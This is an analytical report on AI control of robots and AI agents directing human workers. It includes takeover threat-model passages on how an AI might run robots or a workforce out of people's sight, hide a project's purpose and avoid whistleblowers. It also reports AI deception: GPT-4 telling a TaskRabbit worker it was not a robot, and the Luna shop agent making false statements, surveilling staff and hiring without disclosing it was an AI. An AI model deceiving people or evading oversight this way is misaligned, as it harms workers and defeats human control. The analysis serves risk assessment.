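Among the 21 language models in Playground's index, the better programmers are mostly also better at controlling robots. The rank correlation between the two skills is 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) similarly finds that models with higher scores on general tests of vision, coding and reasoning about physical situations tend to score higher at using robots.

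If more generally capable models are also better at controlling robots, AI companies will narrow the sensorimotor gap as a side effect of improving their models for other work. The gap would then depend more on reasoning than Moravec's paradox suggests, and Binder's inference from remote work to robots would look stronger. It would also be harder to argue that robots will stay weak for decades no matter how well AI reasons.

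Playground conjectures instead that the leading companies have trained their newest models specifically to use robots. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds of winning by about nine, and Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points above. Adjusting for general intelligence as well barely changes these gaps. From Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84 but the robot rating rose only 70 points, whereas from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose 317 points. Playground acknowledges that public results cannot identify the cause.

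Reasoning alone is not enough to control a robot well. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of its RoboDojo trials, using the same controls as GPT-6 Astra. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) started from a reasoning model that succeeded in one of 540 trials. But if practice in simulation can teach these models what they lack, that practice will be far easier to get than Goldberg's 100,000 years of robot data. Progress would then depend partly on what a few companies choose to train for, and that is a much weaker barrier than a fundamental difficulty with perception and movement.

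Others object that controlling a robot by slowly writing code does not count as dexterity. In October, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported a simulated contest in which four general models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated policy at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it with both hands after someone told it to use the handles.

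易 argues that general models cannot yet manage this kind of physical contact alone. Gemini Robotics 2.5, a dedicated VLA, raised its success rate at picking up pastries with tongs from 5% to 100%, and at closing a toolbox from zero to 93%. (By this account, the 30–100% that Google DeepMind reported across its tests was a relative improvement, not a range of success rates.)

General language models and learned robot policies may work best together. On ten RoboDojo tasks in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% when it could also use a learned robot policy. With the policy, it folded clothes in all five trials instead of two, but it did worse at sorting objects.

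The objection about dexterity is weaker than it was in September. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds on them have risen 21-fold since. The model can also avoid the delay by finishing its thinking before the robot moves. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes programs that researchers developed with Claude Opus 5.5 for eight tasks on a real two-armed robot. The programs succeeded in 92% of trials, with no involvement from the model during them. A finished program can run as fast as the robot allows and uses no tokens, but if it doesn't cover a situation, the robot has to wait for the model to write another.

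## From demonstration to reliable deployment

Folding a shirt once shows only that a robot can do it. Anyone who wants to deploy the robot also needs to know how often it fails, how long it runs before a person has to help, and what a failure costs. Companies publish these figures far less often than demonstration videos.

### What a video leaves out

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task one time in five. If its makers film 20 attempts, they have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of recording at least one success to publish. The clip would look the same if the robot had succeeded 19 times out of 20.

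The makers also choose the scene, so they can use the table, lighting and shirt the robot practised with, and a viewer has no way to tell. Editing can remove the minute when someone untangled the sleeves, and speeding up the video hides how slowly the robot moves.

In some demonstrations, a person is controlling the robot. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?*, viewers spotted a gloved human hand making the same movements. Musk added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. The video was still evidence that the robot's hands could fold a shirt, but it gave no evidence of what the software could do.

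Public contests remove some of these doubts, because nobody can reshoot a race in front of a crowd. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, robots boxed, played football and attempted tasks modelled on work in factories, restaurants and emergencies. But the organisers choose the course, and each event is short. The robot that beat Usain Bolt's time had to stay upright for less than nine seconds, and an eight-hour shift is more than 3,000 times as long.

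### What a reliability claim has to state

In an article in The Conversation, Fung proposes more useful tests, including whether a robot notices its own mistakes and how long it can work before someone has to step in. A company has to publish several figures together to show how its robot performs on these tests.

A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of a robot's reliability. A robot that succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts has a success rate of 96%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%. Rare failures take more trials to measure. If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that a robot fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester therefore needs about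 3,000 successes in a row, which takes 50 hours at one attempt a minute.

The length of the run also matters, because motors heat up, batteries drain and cables work loose over time. Speed matters too, since a robot that takes ten times as long as a person may be useless even if it is reliable.

The company also has to decide what counts as a failure, such as whether to include a bracket that the robot drops and picks up again, or a job that a person rescues halfway through. Safety stops are also hard to classify. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts the robot when a person comes close and lets it resume only when the space is empty. That is the right behaviour, but in a busy aisle the robot could spend much of its shift stopped without failing a task.

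Finally, a claim has to describe the range of settings it covers, because small differences in a task can greatly change the result. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's model succeeded 32% of the time at a dustpan task, according to Humanoid.guide. In November the company reported that its new model swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from zero for an earlier model. One model can hardly have scored both 32% and zero on the same test, so the two tests must have differed in set-up, scoring or the model used for comparison.

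The laundry run that DeGeurin described comes closer to a proper claim of reliability than most demonstrations do, because Gobano Robotics reported the run's duration, success rate and speed. However, the robot folded only white towels.

### Ninety-six per cent at Mercedes-Benz

The best-known factory result of late 2026 has more gaps. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November, it also reported a trial with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, the Texas company that makes the Apollo 2 humanoid. The trial ran on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from a bulk bin in the order the line would need them and put each in the matching container, a task car makers call kitting or sequencing. A separate model kept track of the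 job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were, or the line's cycle time (the time allowed for each unit of work). Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept, so the robot is not yet in regular use there.

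The meaning of a 96% success rate also depends on what counts as one success. Suppose a full kit has ten brackets. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, it completes only about 66% of kits without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If it instead completes 96% of kits without a mistake, it must place about 99.6% of brackets correctly, which is about a tenth of the error rate per bracket.

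The next table shows what different success rates would mean for a robot assumed to complete 60 cycles an hour. In the ten-step column, each cycle counts as one step of a longer job.

| Success per cycle | Ten steps without a mistake | Failures per hour | Failures per eight-hour shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 2.4 | 19 | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
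| 99.9% | 99% | 0.06 | 0.5 | 17 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 167 hours |

At a 96% success rate, somebody has to stay near the robot. If each rescue takes two minutes, each robot needs nearly five minutes of a person's time every hour, so one attendant could look after at most 12 robots, and fewer in practice because some would fail at the same time. At 99.9%, the same attendant could in principle look after 500.

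Mistakes matter more when other people are waiting. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, points out that a robot folding cloth can correct a bad grasp and lose only a second, whereas a dropped bracket on a car line stops the station and everything behind it. Factories therefore want thousands of consecutive cycles at one station without a manual reset, and hundreds of demonstrated skills are no substitute. That standard is right for work on the moving line but too strict for kitting. If the robot fills a container ten minutes before the line needs it, there is time to pick up a dropped bracket. Putting the wrong bracket in the right place is worse, because people may not notice until a worker tries to fit it.

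The Mercedes result is worth taking seriously. It came from real production lines, and Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved there and that a few weeks of additional training improved it a great deal, as reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). A company that wants one task done well may not need to wait for a robot that can do everything.

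But the same model was far less reliable at most of the household tasks with published scores. It took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75% of the time, untied a ribbon bow 70% of the time, hung up a cardigan 62% of the time and folded trousers 40% of the time. The earlier model had never succeeded at four of these five tasks, counting the dustpan task. Going from zero to 40% in one release is fast progress, but 40% is still far from 99.9%.

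### Why the last failures take longest

Engineers improve a robot by finding out why it fails, but failures become rarer as the robot improves. At 60 cycles an hour, collecting 30 failures takes about 12 hours if the robot succeeds 96% of the time, 500 hours at 99.9%, and 5,000 hours at 99.99%.

A large fleet shortens the wait. A hundred robots at 99.9% would produce the 30 failures in five hours, provided they all run the same software and do similar work. This favours companies that already have robots in paid jobs. Goldberg also hopes to close the data gap by deploying robots this way.

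AI can also speed up the diagnosis. Google DeepMind's general model, Gemini 4 Argon, works out likely causes from videos of failed attempts and tests possible fixes in simulation and on real robots, according to 智东西. It also generates thousands of variations of a scene for practice. That could expose some rare problems before a robot encounters them at work, but simulators model friction and contact poorly, which limits how many they can reveal.

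### Robots with jobs

Humanoid robots have been working in a few factories and warehouses since 2024. The fullest record comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November 2025 the California company Figure reported that its Figure 02 robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding there over an 11-month project. They ran for about 1,250 hours, loading roughly 72 parts an hour. That running time equals about 125 ten-hour shifts, enough to cover only about half the working days in 11 months. Figure said the forearm failed more often than any other hardware. It gave a target of zero human interventions per shift but didn't report how many there were. Fortune had reported in April 2025 that only one robot was working at the plant at a time, so these figures describe a long trial of very few machines.

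The newer Figure 03 has since taken over a different job there, Boeriu (2026) reported in June in *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*. According to Сергеев (2026), in *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов*, it sorts incoming parts and places them in carts in the order the line needs, and simpler automated vehicles then take the carts to the line. Apollo 2 did similar work for Mercedes-Benz. Sequencing parts this way suits today's robots because the parts are rigid, the choice of parts is limited, and the work happens before the parts reach the line. Boeriu calls the project a deployment, but eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) describes BMW's work in Spartanburg and Leipzig, Germany, as expanded testing. Without a count of hours and interventions, either term could be fair.

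Batteries also limit how many hours a robot can work. Figure says that the 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery in Figure 03 lasts five hours at peak performance, and the robot charges at 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet. A full charge would therefore take at least 70 minutes, so one robot could work for at most about 80% of the day. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a battery life of 90 minutes to five hours for humanoids in general.

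Agility Robotics has the longest commercial record among humanoid makers. Its robot Digit has moved plastic boxes called totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO since 2024. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. That is an achievement for a humanoid in a paid job, but it averages about 200 totes a day. A person moving one tote a minute would move 200 in under three and a half hours.

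GXO now plans to use Apollo on a larger scale. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the two companies will begin expanded trials of picking, packing, sorting and moving cases in 2027. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, the first will start work in North America late that year, and as many as 1,000 could follow worldwide over four years. Even 1,000 robots would be a small workforce for a global logistics company. GXO will use the robots as a service instead of buying them, an arrangement that usually leaves the maker with some of the cost when a robot keeps stopping.

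Robots that don't have to resemble people can already be deployed in large numbers. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had put its millionth robot to work. Most of these machines carry shelves or carts across floors that Amazon designed for them, so they hardly need hands. Vulcan, a newer Amazon robot with a sense of touch, picks items from crowded fabric bins and puts others away. At its launch, Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses and request help from a person with the rest. The ability to request help may matter more than a slightly higher success rate, because a robot that can detect a job it can't do avoids many of the failures that someone would have to clear up.

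### Shipments and useful work

A robot counts as shipped when it leaves the factory, whatever it does afterwards. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 therefore measures manufacturing, not how many robots are working.

Chinese companies made most of them. Unitree, one of the largest makers, earned most of its humanoid income in 2025 from research and education, according to its stock-market listing prospectus. Its customers were buying robots to study and program. UBTECH sells its Walker S2 to factories, but in early 2026 Michael Tam, an executive at the company, told the Financial Times that it was only 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. That is an unusually frank figure from a manufacturer. Even at that level, a robot could be worth buying if it is cheap and can run at night.

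Tesla has confirmed series production of Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, according to Сергеев. But Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's own factories were not yet using the robot in any material way. Tesla owns the robot and the factory, so it doesn't need an outside customer's permission to use Optimus, and it has a strong reason to do so as soon as the robot saves money.

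Home robots are further behind. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested 1X's NEO in October 2025, when the company began taking orders at $20,000. A person controlled the robot during every chore she watched, and the robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Families who buy one may get useful housework from it, but people will do some of that work by controlling the robot. Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, told The Next Web in 2026 that true dexterity was still a distant goal, and that people adjust after one or two mistakes while robots learn far less efficiently.

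### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much longer record than humanoids, and better results. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

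This is strong evidence that a machine can do a dangerous physical task more safely than people, in traffic that nobody has arranged for it. It also shows how much driving the evidence takes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the 3/p rule to American roads, where about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a company would need

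3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Waymo has only now driven about that far. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same miles support a much firmer conclusion about injuries.

A good average can also hide a weakness in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction zone and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

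The construction zone shows how failures in a fleet differ from failures in a workforce. One human driver may misread a road sign that the next reads correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. The table treats every attempt as independent, so it understates the risk of many failures at once. A software fix can correct every car together, but a regulator that sees several cars make the same mistake has good reason to stop them all until the company has fixed it.

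Driving is easier than housework in one respect, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things. Google's self-driving car project took 11 years to reach a public driverless service and six more to reach half a million rides a week. Robots that handle objects start with better AI than Google had in 2009, but they face a wider range of tasks and may not be deployed any sooner.

### The robots that could afford to stop

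Starship Technologies, founded in 2014, chose an easier task. Its six-wheeled robots carry food and groceries along pavements at about walking pace. A small robot that gets stuck on a pavement can usually wait for a remote operator, whereas a self-driving car that stops on a freeway is still dangerous. The company could therefore begin commercial deliveries in 2018 with robots that still needed help.

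Sidewalk delivery robots worked early but spread slowly. By October 2025, Starship had about 2,700 robots and had completed more than nine million deliveries. DoorDash, the American delivery company, handles almost as many orders in a single day. Starship did much of its business on university campuses, which have good paths, little traffic and a single landowner who can give permission. Elsewhere, the rules can differ from city to city. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2017 to allow no more than nine delivery robots in the city, and only for testing.

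Starship's history supports Brooks's point that machines spread slowly even after they work, but it is weaker evidence about an AI with a large project of its own. A delivery robot replaces a cheap human trip, so society loses little from a slow rollout and nobody is in a hurry. Governments and companies might remove barriers to deployment much faster for robots that gave them a large military or economic advantage.

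### Which work can fail and try again

The reliability an AI would need depends on the task. A retry can make a mediocre robot much more reliable. If a robot succeeds 96% of the time and gets one more chance after each failure, it succeeds 1 − 0.04², or 99.84%, of the time. This requires that the robot notices the failure, that the failure damages nothing, and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A robot that fails to pick up a bracket because it is lying flat against the bottom of a bin may fail again for the same reason.

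Digging, hauling, sorting scrap and picking fruit meet these conditions reasonably well. So does much manufacturing, if a machine can inspect the parts and reject the bad ones. A factory that scraps a tenth of its gearboxes wastes material and time, but it can still ship good ones. Failures are often tolerable in laboratory work too, since researchers expect to repeat experiments. In all these kinds of work, an AI could make up for clumsy robots by using more of them.

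Work on people and on systems that must never stop leaves much less room for error. A surgeon cannot discard a bad result, and neither can a robot lifting a patient out of bed. Repairing a live power line also allows few mistakes. A data centre falls in between, because its operators can leave a dead server in the rack for a week, but a failed cooling system may force them to shut down within minutes.

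Attacks can usually tolerate more failure than construction can. An attacker who sends 100 cheap drones at a target may need only a few to arrive, while the defenders have to stop nearly all of them. The unreliability of robots is therefore less reassuring when they are used as weapons than when they are used in factories.

Robots would need to be even more reliable if an AI wanted to use them without people's knowledge. A company can call a technician when its robot jams, but calling one to a hidden workshop would reveal its location. The AI's robots would have to recover from almost every failure without human help, and Domae and colleagues found that safe recovery was the stage of robotics researchers had worked on least.

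In an open project, the robots could fail often as long as people were willing to rescue them. Denain and Rivière thought manufacturers could plausibly be making as many as 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If each robot ran 60 cycles an hour, completed 96% of them without help, and needed two minutes for each rescue, 10 million robots would need at least 800,000 attendants on duty at any moment. At 99.9%, they would need 20,000.

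## People as the hands of an AI: hiring and directing workers

If people are willing to rescue stuck robots for pay, an AI could also pay them to do the whole job. That would avoid the sensorimotor gap, because people are already skilled with their hands. Experiments since 2023 suggest that workers are fairly easy to find for small jobs, but in each experiment people had set up much of what the AI seemed to do alone.

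### The TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit investigating whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. A worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, asked, apparently as a joke, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the worker then solved the CAPTCHA.

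In the test, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the steps on the website, while GPT-4 decided what to write. The story nevertheless spread as the first time an AI had hired a human. The test showed that a model could get past a worker's doubts, but not that it could find, hire and pay someone by itself.

### A marketplace for software that needs hands

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets software do those steps too. Agents (programs that can take actions as well as answer questions) can connect to it directly, post a task and choose a worker. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the requester specifies the job, the place and the proof required. The site holds the payment until the requester approves the proof. It advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles.

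For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 listings two weeks after the launch. The median pay was $25. Ninety-nine listings had arrived through the channels meant for software, and the busiest account using them posted 20 jobs, with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. One account requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell. Some listings sought help with fraud or impersonation. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but they could do this without hiring anyone, so it is unclear how many jobs people did.

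By May the site was busier. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, counted 779 genuine task listings, of which 676 were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. These labels are poor evidence of who posted a listing. In February all 99 listings posted through software channels were labelled "human", and a person can also use an account labelled as a bot. Still, the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

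Only about half of the 779 listings required physical action. Among those labelled as coming from agents, the share was 75%, but just 20 account names had posted all of those listings. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779.

This table lists a few jobs that are better documented. Pérez Colomé describes the first two, Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes the third, and The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes the last.

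| Task | Pay offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a sign in Budapest for two hours | $70 | Done |
| Walk in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes, on video | €9 | Done |
| Return a lobster to the sea and film it | $270 | Done, but the worker complained of not being paid |
| Deliver flowers to Anthropic's office | $110 | Not done |

The customer behind the Budapest sign reading "An AI hired me for this job" was Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the site. People also helped run the lobster agent, and they said they had sent the money. The flower delivery was a marketing stunt for a startup. Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, considered taking that job but hesitated, and the agent sent ten messages within 24 hours. Rogers then took a taxi to collect flyers for another job, but they were not there, and Rogers earned nothing from two days of work.

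The site had more than 500,000 registered workers within two weeks, hundreds for every listing that either study found. Signing up is free, so we can't infer from this how many would turn up for a hard or unpleasant job. For small, harmless errands, though, the site was short of customers with money and a sensible task. Two rival sites that YeckehZaare searched in May had one listing between them.

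### The shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run real businesses, went further in the spring of 2026. It opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and made an AI agent called Luna the manager. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It also had a company credit card, a phone, email and the shop's security cameras, according to AI Directory. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and found contractors to paint the shop. It then advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, without telling the applicants that it was an AI.

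Andon Labs supplied everything that requires a legal person. Fortune (2026) reports that the company formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay. The shop is therefore a good test of whether an AI can manage people who already have a dependable employer, but it provides little evidence about whether people would work for an AI that could offer only its own promises.

Luna was an erratic manager. The OECD's incident summary, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists false statements about the shop, surveillance of the staff and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but had forgotten it until someone reminded it, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). People at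 Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026). A reporter who visited in September found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Many new shops with human managers also lose money, and Luna first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is now well behind the best models. One worker was often late despite repeated warnings, but most of the reported failures were Luna's. KTVU reported soon after the shop opened that Luna had made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders.

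Andon Labs' newer café in Stockholm had the same trouble. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the manager, an agent called Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's strangest purchases.

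Chapman points out that a plan for people can be simple because they will act sensibly. Sensible workers can also make up for a bad plan, as the baristas did when they corrected Mona. But they could do this only because they knew what a sandwich was for. Workers who did not know the purpose of their instructions would have caught fewer of the mistakes.

### Orders from a scanner

Simpler software has been directing workers for years, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. In many large warehouses, a handheld scanner shows a worker which shelf to go to and what to take, then gives the next instruction as soon as the worker scans the item.

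Bai, Dai and colleagues ran a 15-day experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba (*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, 2022). Half the workers received their lists of items from a machine and half from a person, although the same rule decided who got which list. The machine group considered the process fairer and picked items about 16–18% more efficiently. Fifteen days is too short to tell whether the effect lasts, but the result counts against the idea that people will naturally resent taking orders from software.

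But workers don't always follow their instructions. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes another experiment at Alibaba, in which software told packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, sometimes because they had found a better solution and sometimes because they could not make the items fit or did not want to try. The researchers then changed the software to predict when a packer would switch to a bigger box and to suggest one in advance, which cut packing time for those packages by 4.5%.

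Stricter systems need a supply of replacement workers. In 2019 The Verge published documents showing that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. Amazon's software tracked each worker's speed and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, though the company said managers could overrule it. The New York Times reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers had been about 150% a year even before the pandemic, which means replacing the equivalent of the whole workforce every eight months. The software does not explain all of this turnover, since pay, injuries and night shifts also make people leave. An employer can sustain such turnover if new workers can learn the job in days, but not if it takes them years.

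Ride-hailing drivers have more room to resist. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) found Uber drivers organising to log off together so that the app would register a shortage of cars and raise fares. Drivers also leave, and Hall and Krueger found that only slightly more than half of Uber's American drivers were still active a year after starting.

### A lawsuit about direction without pay

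In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide* (Agraz, 2026) reports that Jonathan died by suicide on 2 October 2025 and that his father filed the case in a federal court in California. The complaint alleges that Jonathan had formed an intense relationship with Gemini, Google's chatbot. It also alleges that Gemini directed him to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's international airport and leave no evidence or surviving witnesses (O'Brien, 2026).

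According to the complaint, Gavalas drove 90 minutes to a place near the airport and gave up when a truck he expected did not arrive. No attack took place. He died a few days later, and the complaint alleges that Gemini coached him towards suicide.

Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes Google as saying that Gemini told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and that it is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. Google did not address the specific allegations about Miami, according to Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims*.

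If the allegations are true, a chatbot led someone to attempt a dangerous physical act without offering wages or acting through an employer or office. That would go well beyond the petition-signing that researchers have measured, but it would be very different from recruiting a workforce. The complaint describes a vulnerable man whose delusional state deepened over two months. Such a person could do terrible harm, but an organiser could not rely on him to keep a schedule or work with others. The case is therefore more worrying as evidence that chatbots could lead people to violence than as evidence that they could direct people to build things.

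### Skills that words can convey

In May 2022 Darren Harrison, a passenger who had never flown an aircraft, landed a small Cessna in Florida after the pilot became incapacitated. An air traffic controller who was also a flying instructor talked him through the landing by radio. So a person can sometimes carry out a skilled physical task on instructions alone. It helped that flying an aircraft involves moving a few controls by amounts that someone else can specify.

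Welding and plastering have no such controls. A welder has to adjust the speed and angle of the hand to the look of the molten metal, and an instructor cannot describe the correction in time. The skill is also tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, and would be hard to put into words even without the delay. An AI could shorten the training by watching each attempt and pointing out errors, but the learner would still have to practice.

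AI advice helps beginners in office work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised how many problems they solved per hour by 14% on average. New and low-skilled workers gained 34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour depends partly on advice working far better than this in manual jobs.

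An AI could avoid the problem by hiring people who already have the skill, as a householder hires an electrician without knowing how to strip a wire. But skilled workers are scarcer than unskilled ones and more likely to ask what the job is for.

### Proof, identity and refusal

Checking the work is harder than assigning it. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings called for a photograph as proof and 27% for a video. A photograph can show that someone held up a sign, but not whether a bolt is tight or whether the concrete under a floor contains enough steel. An AI can check physical work about as well as a human manager in a distant office when an instrument can measure the result, such as a pressure gauge showing that a pipe does not leak, but otherwise it has to trust someone at the site.

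This checking reduces workers' privacy. Nearly a third of the listings called for proof of the worker's identity, and about a fifth called for work or evidence on several occasions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review from September 2026, treats authenticating workers' evidence without invasive surveillance as an unsolved problem and also raises the question of who is liable when an agent's instructions are unlawful.

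JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI as the party doing the hiring. The law therefore has no good way yet to handle an AI that hires people. An unpaid worker needs a person or a company to sue. Banks have to identify their customers, and employers have to check who they are employing and pay taxes. These rules may hardly matter for a $25 errand, but on a construction site some person or company has to sign the contracts, and that signatory can be questioned, fined or told to stop.

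Workers can also report what they see. Suppose each worker on a project that the public would oppose has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. With 1,000 workers, the chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 5,000 workers, it is less than 1%. Hiding the purpose of the work would lower each person's chance of reporting it, so it matters how much people can do without knowing that purpose.

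### What the workers at Oak Ridge knew

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required.

At a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, ran the machines that separated uranium for the atomic bomb. They watched dials and turned knobs to keep the readings within limits. In a contest, they produced more than the scientists who had developed the machines. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, explained that the scientists could not resist investigating every small fluctuation. The women did not need to understand the machines because other people had already reduced the work to reading dials and following rules.

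In other jobs, people worked less effectively when they didn't know what the work was for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that a group of young technicians had been running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began working at night, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in three months. Some of that ninefold gain came from running several problems at once, but the technicians had thought of many of the improvements themselves.

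Feynman also described a visit to Oak Ridge by another physicist, Emilio Segrè, who found workers storing dangerous quantities of uranium solution. The army had not told them, for reasons of secrecy, that enough of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The army had nearly killed people it depended on, and they could not make the plant safe until Feynman went there and explained the physics.

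So people can do specialised work without knowing its purpose, as long as someone who knows it has foreseen nearly everything that could go wrong. This was impossible at Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, and Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they discuss the whole problem freely. Two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. An AI that did the design work itself would need to tell fewer people, which would remove one of the project's main weaknesses. But it would still have to foresee problems like the uranium in the storeroom, and Mona failed to foresee something simpler, that a café without a stove could not cook eggs.

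The Manhattan Project's secrecy also depended on the powers of a wartime government. The government took about 59,000 acres of Tennessee and gave some families only weeks to leave. It asked newspapers not to mention atomic research, read the mail at Los Alamos and hid the cost from most of Congress. Even so, the project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks of secret information. An AI could use the same powers if it worked for a government. Acting alone, it could still divide up the work just as strictly, but it would have no police to deal with leaks.

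## How much machinery can already be moved by computer?

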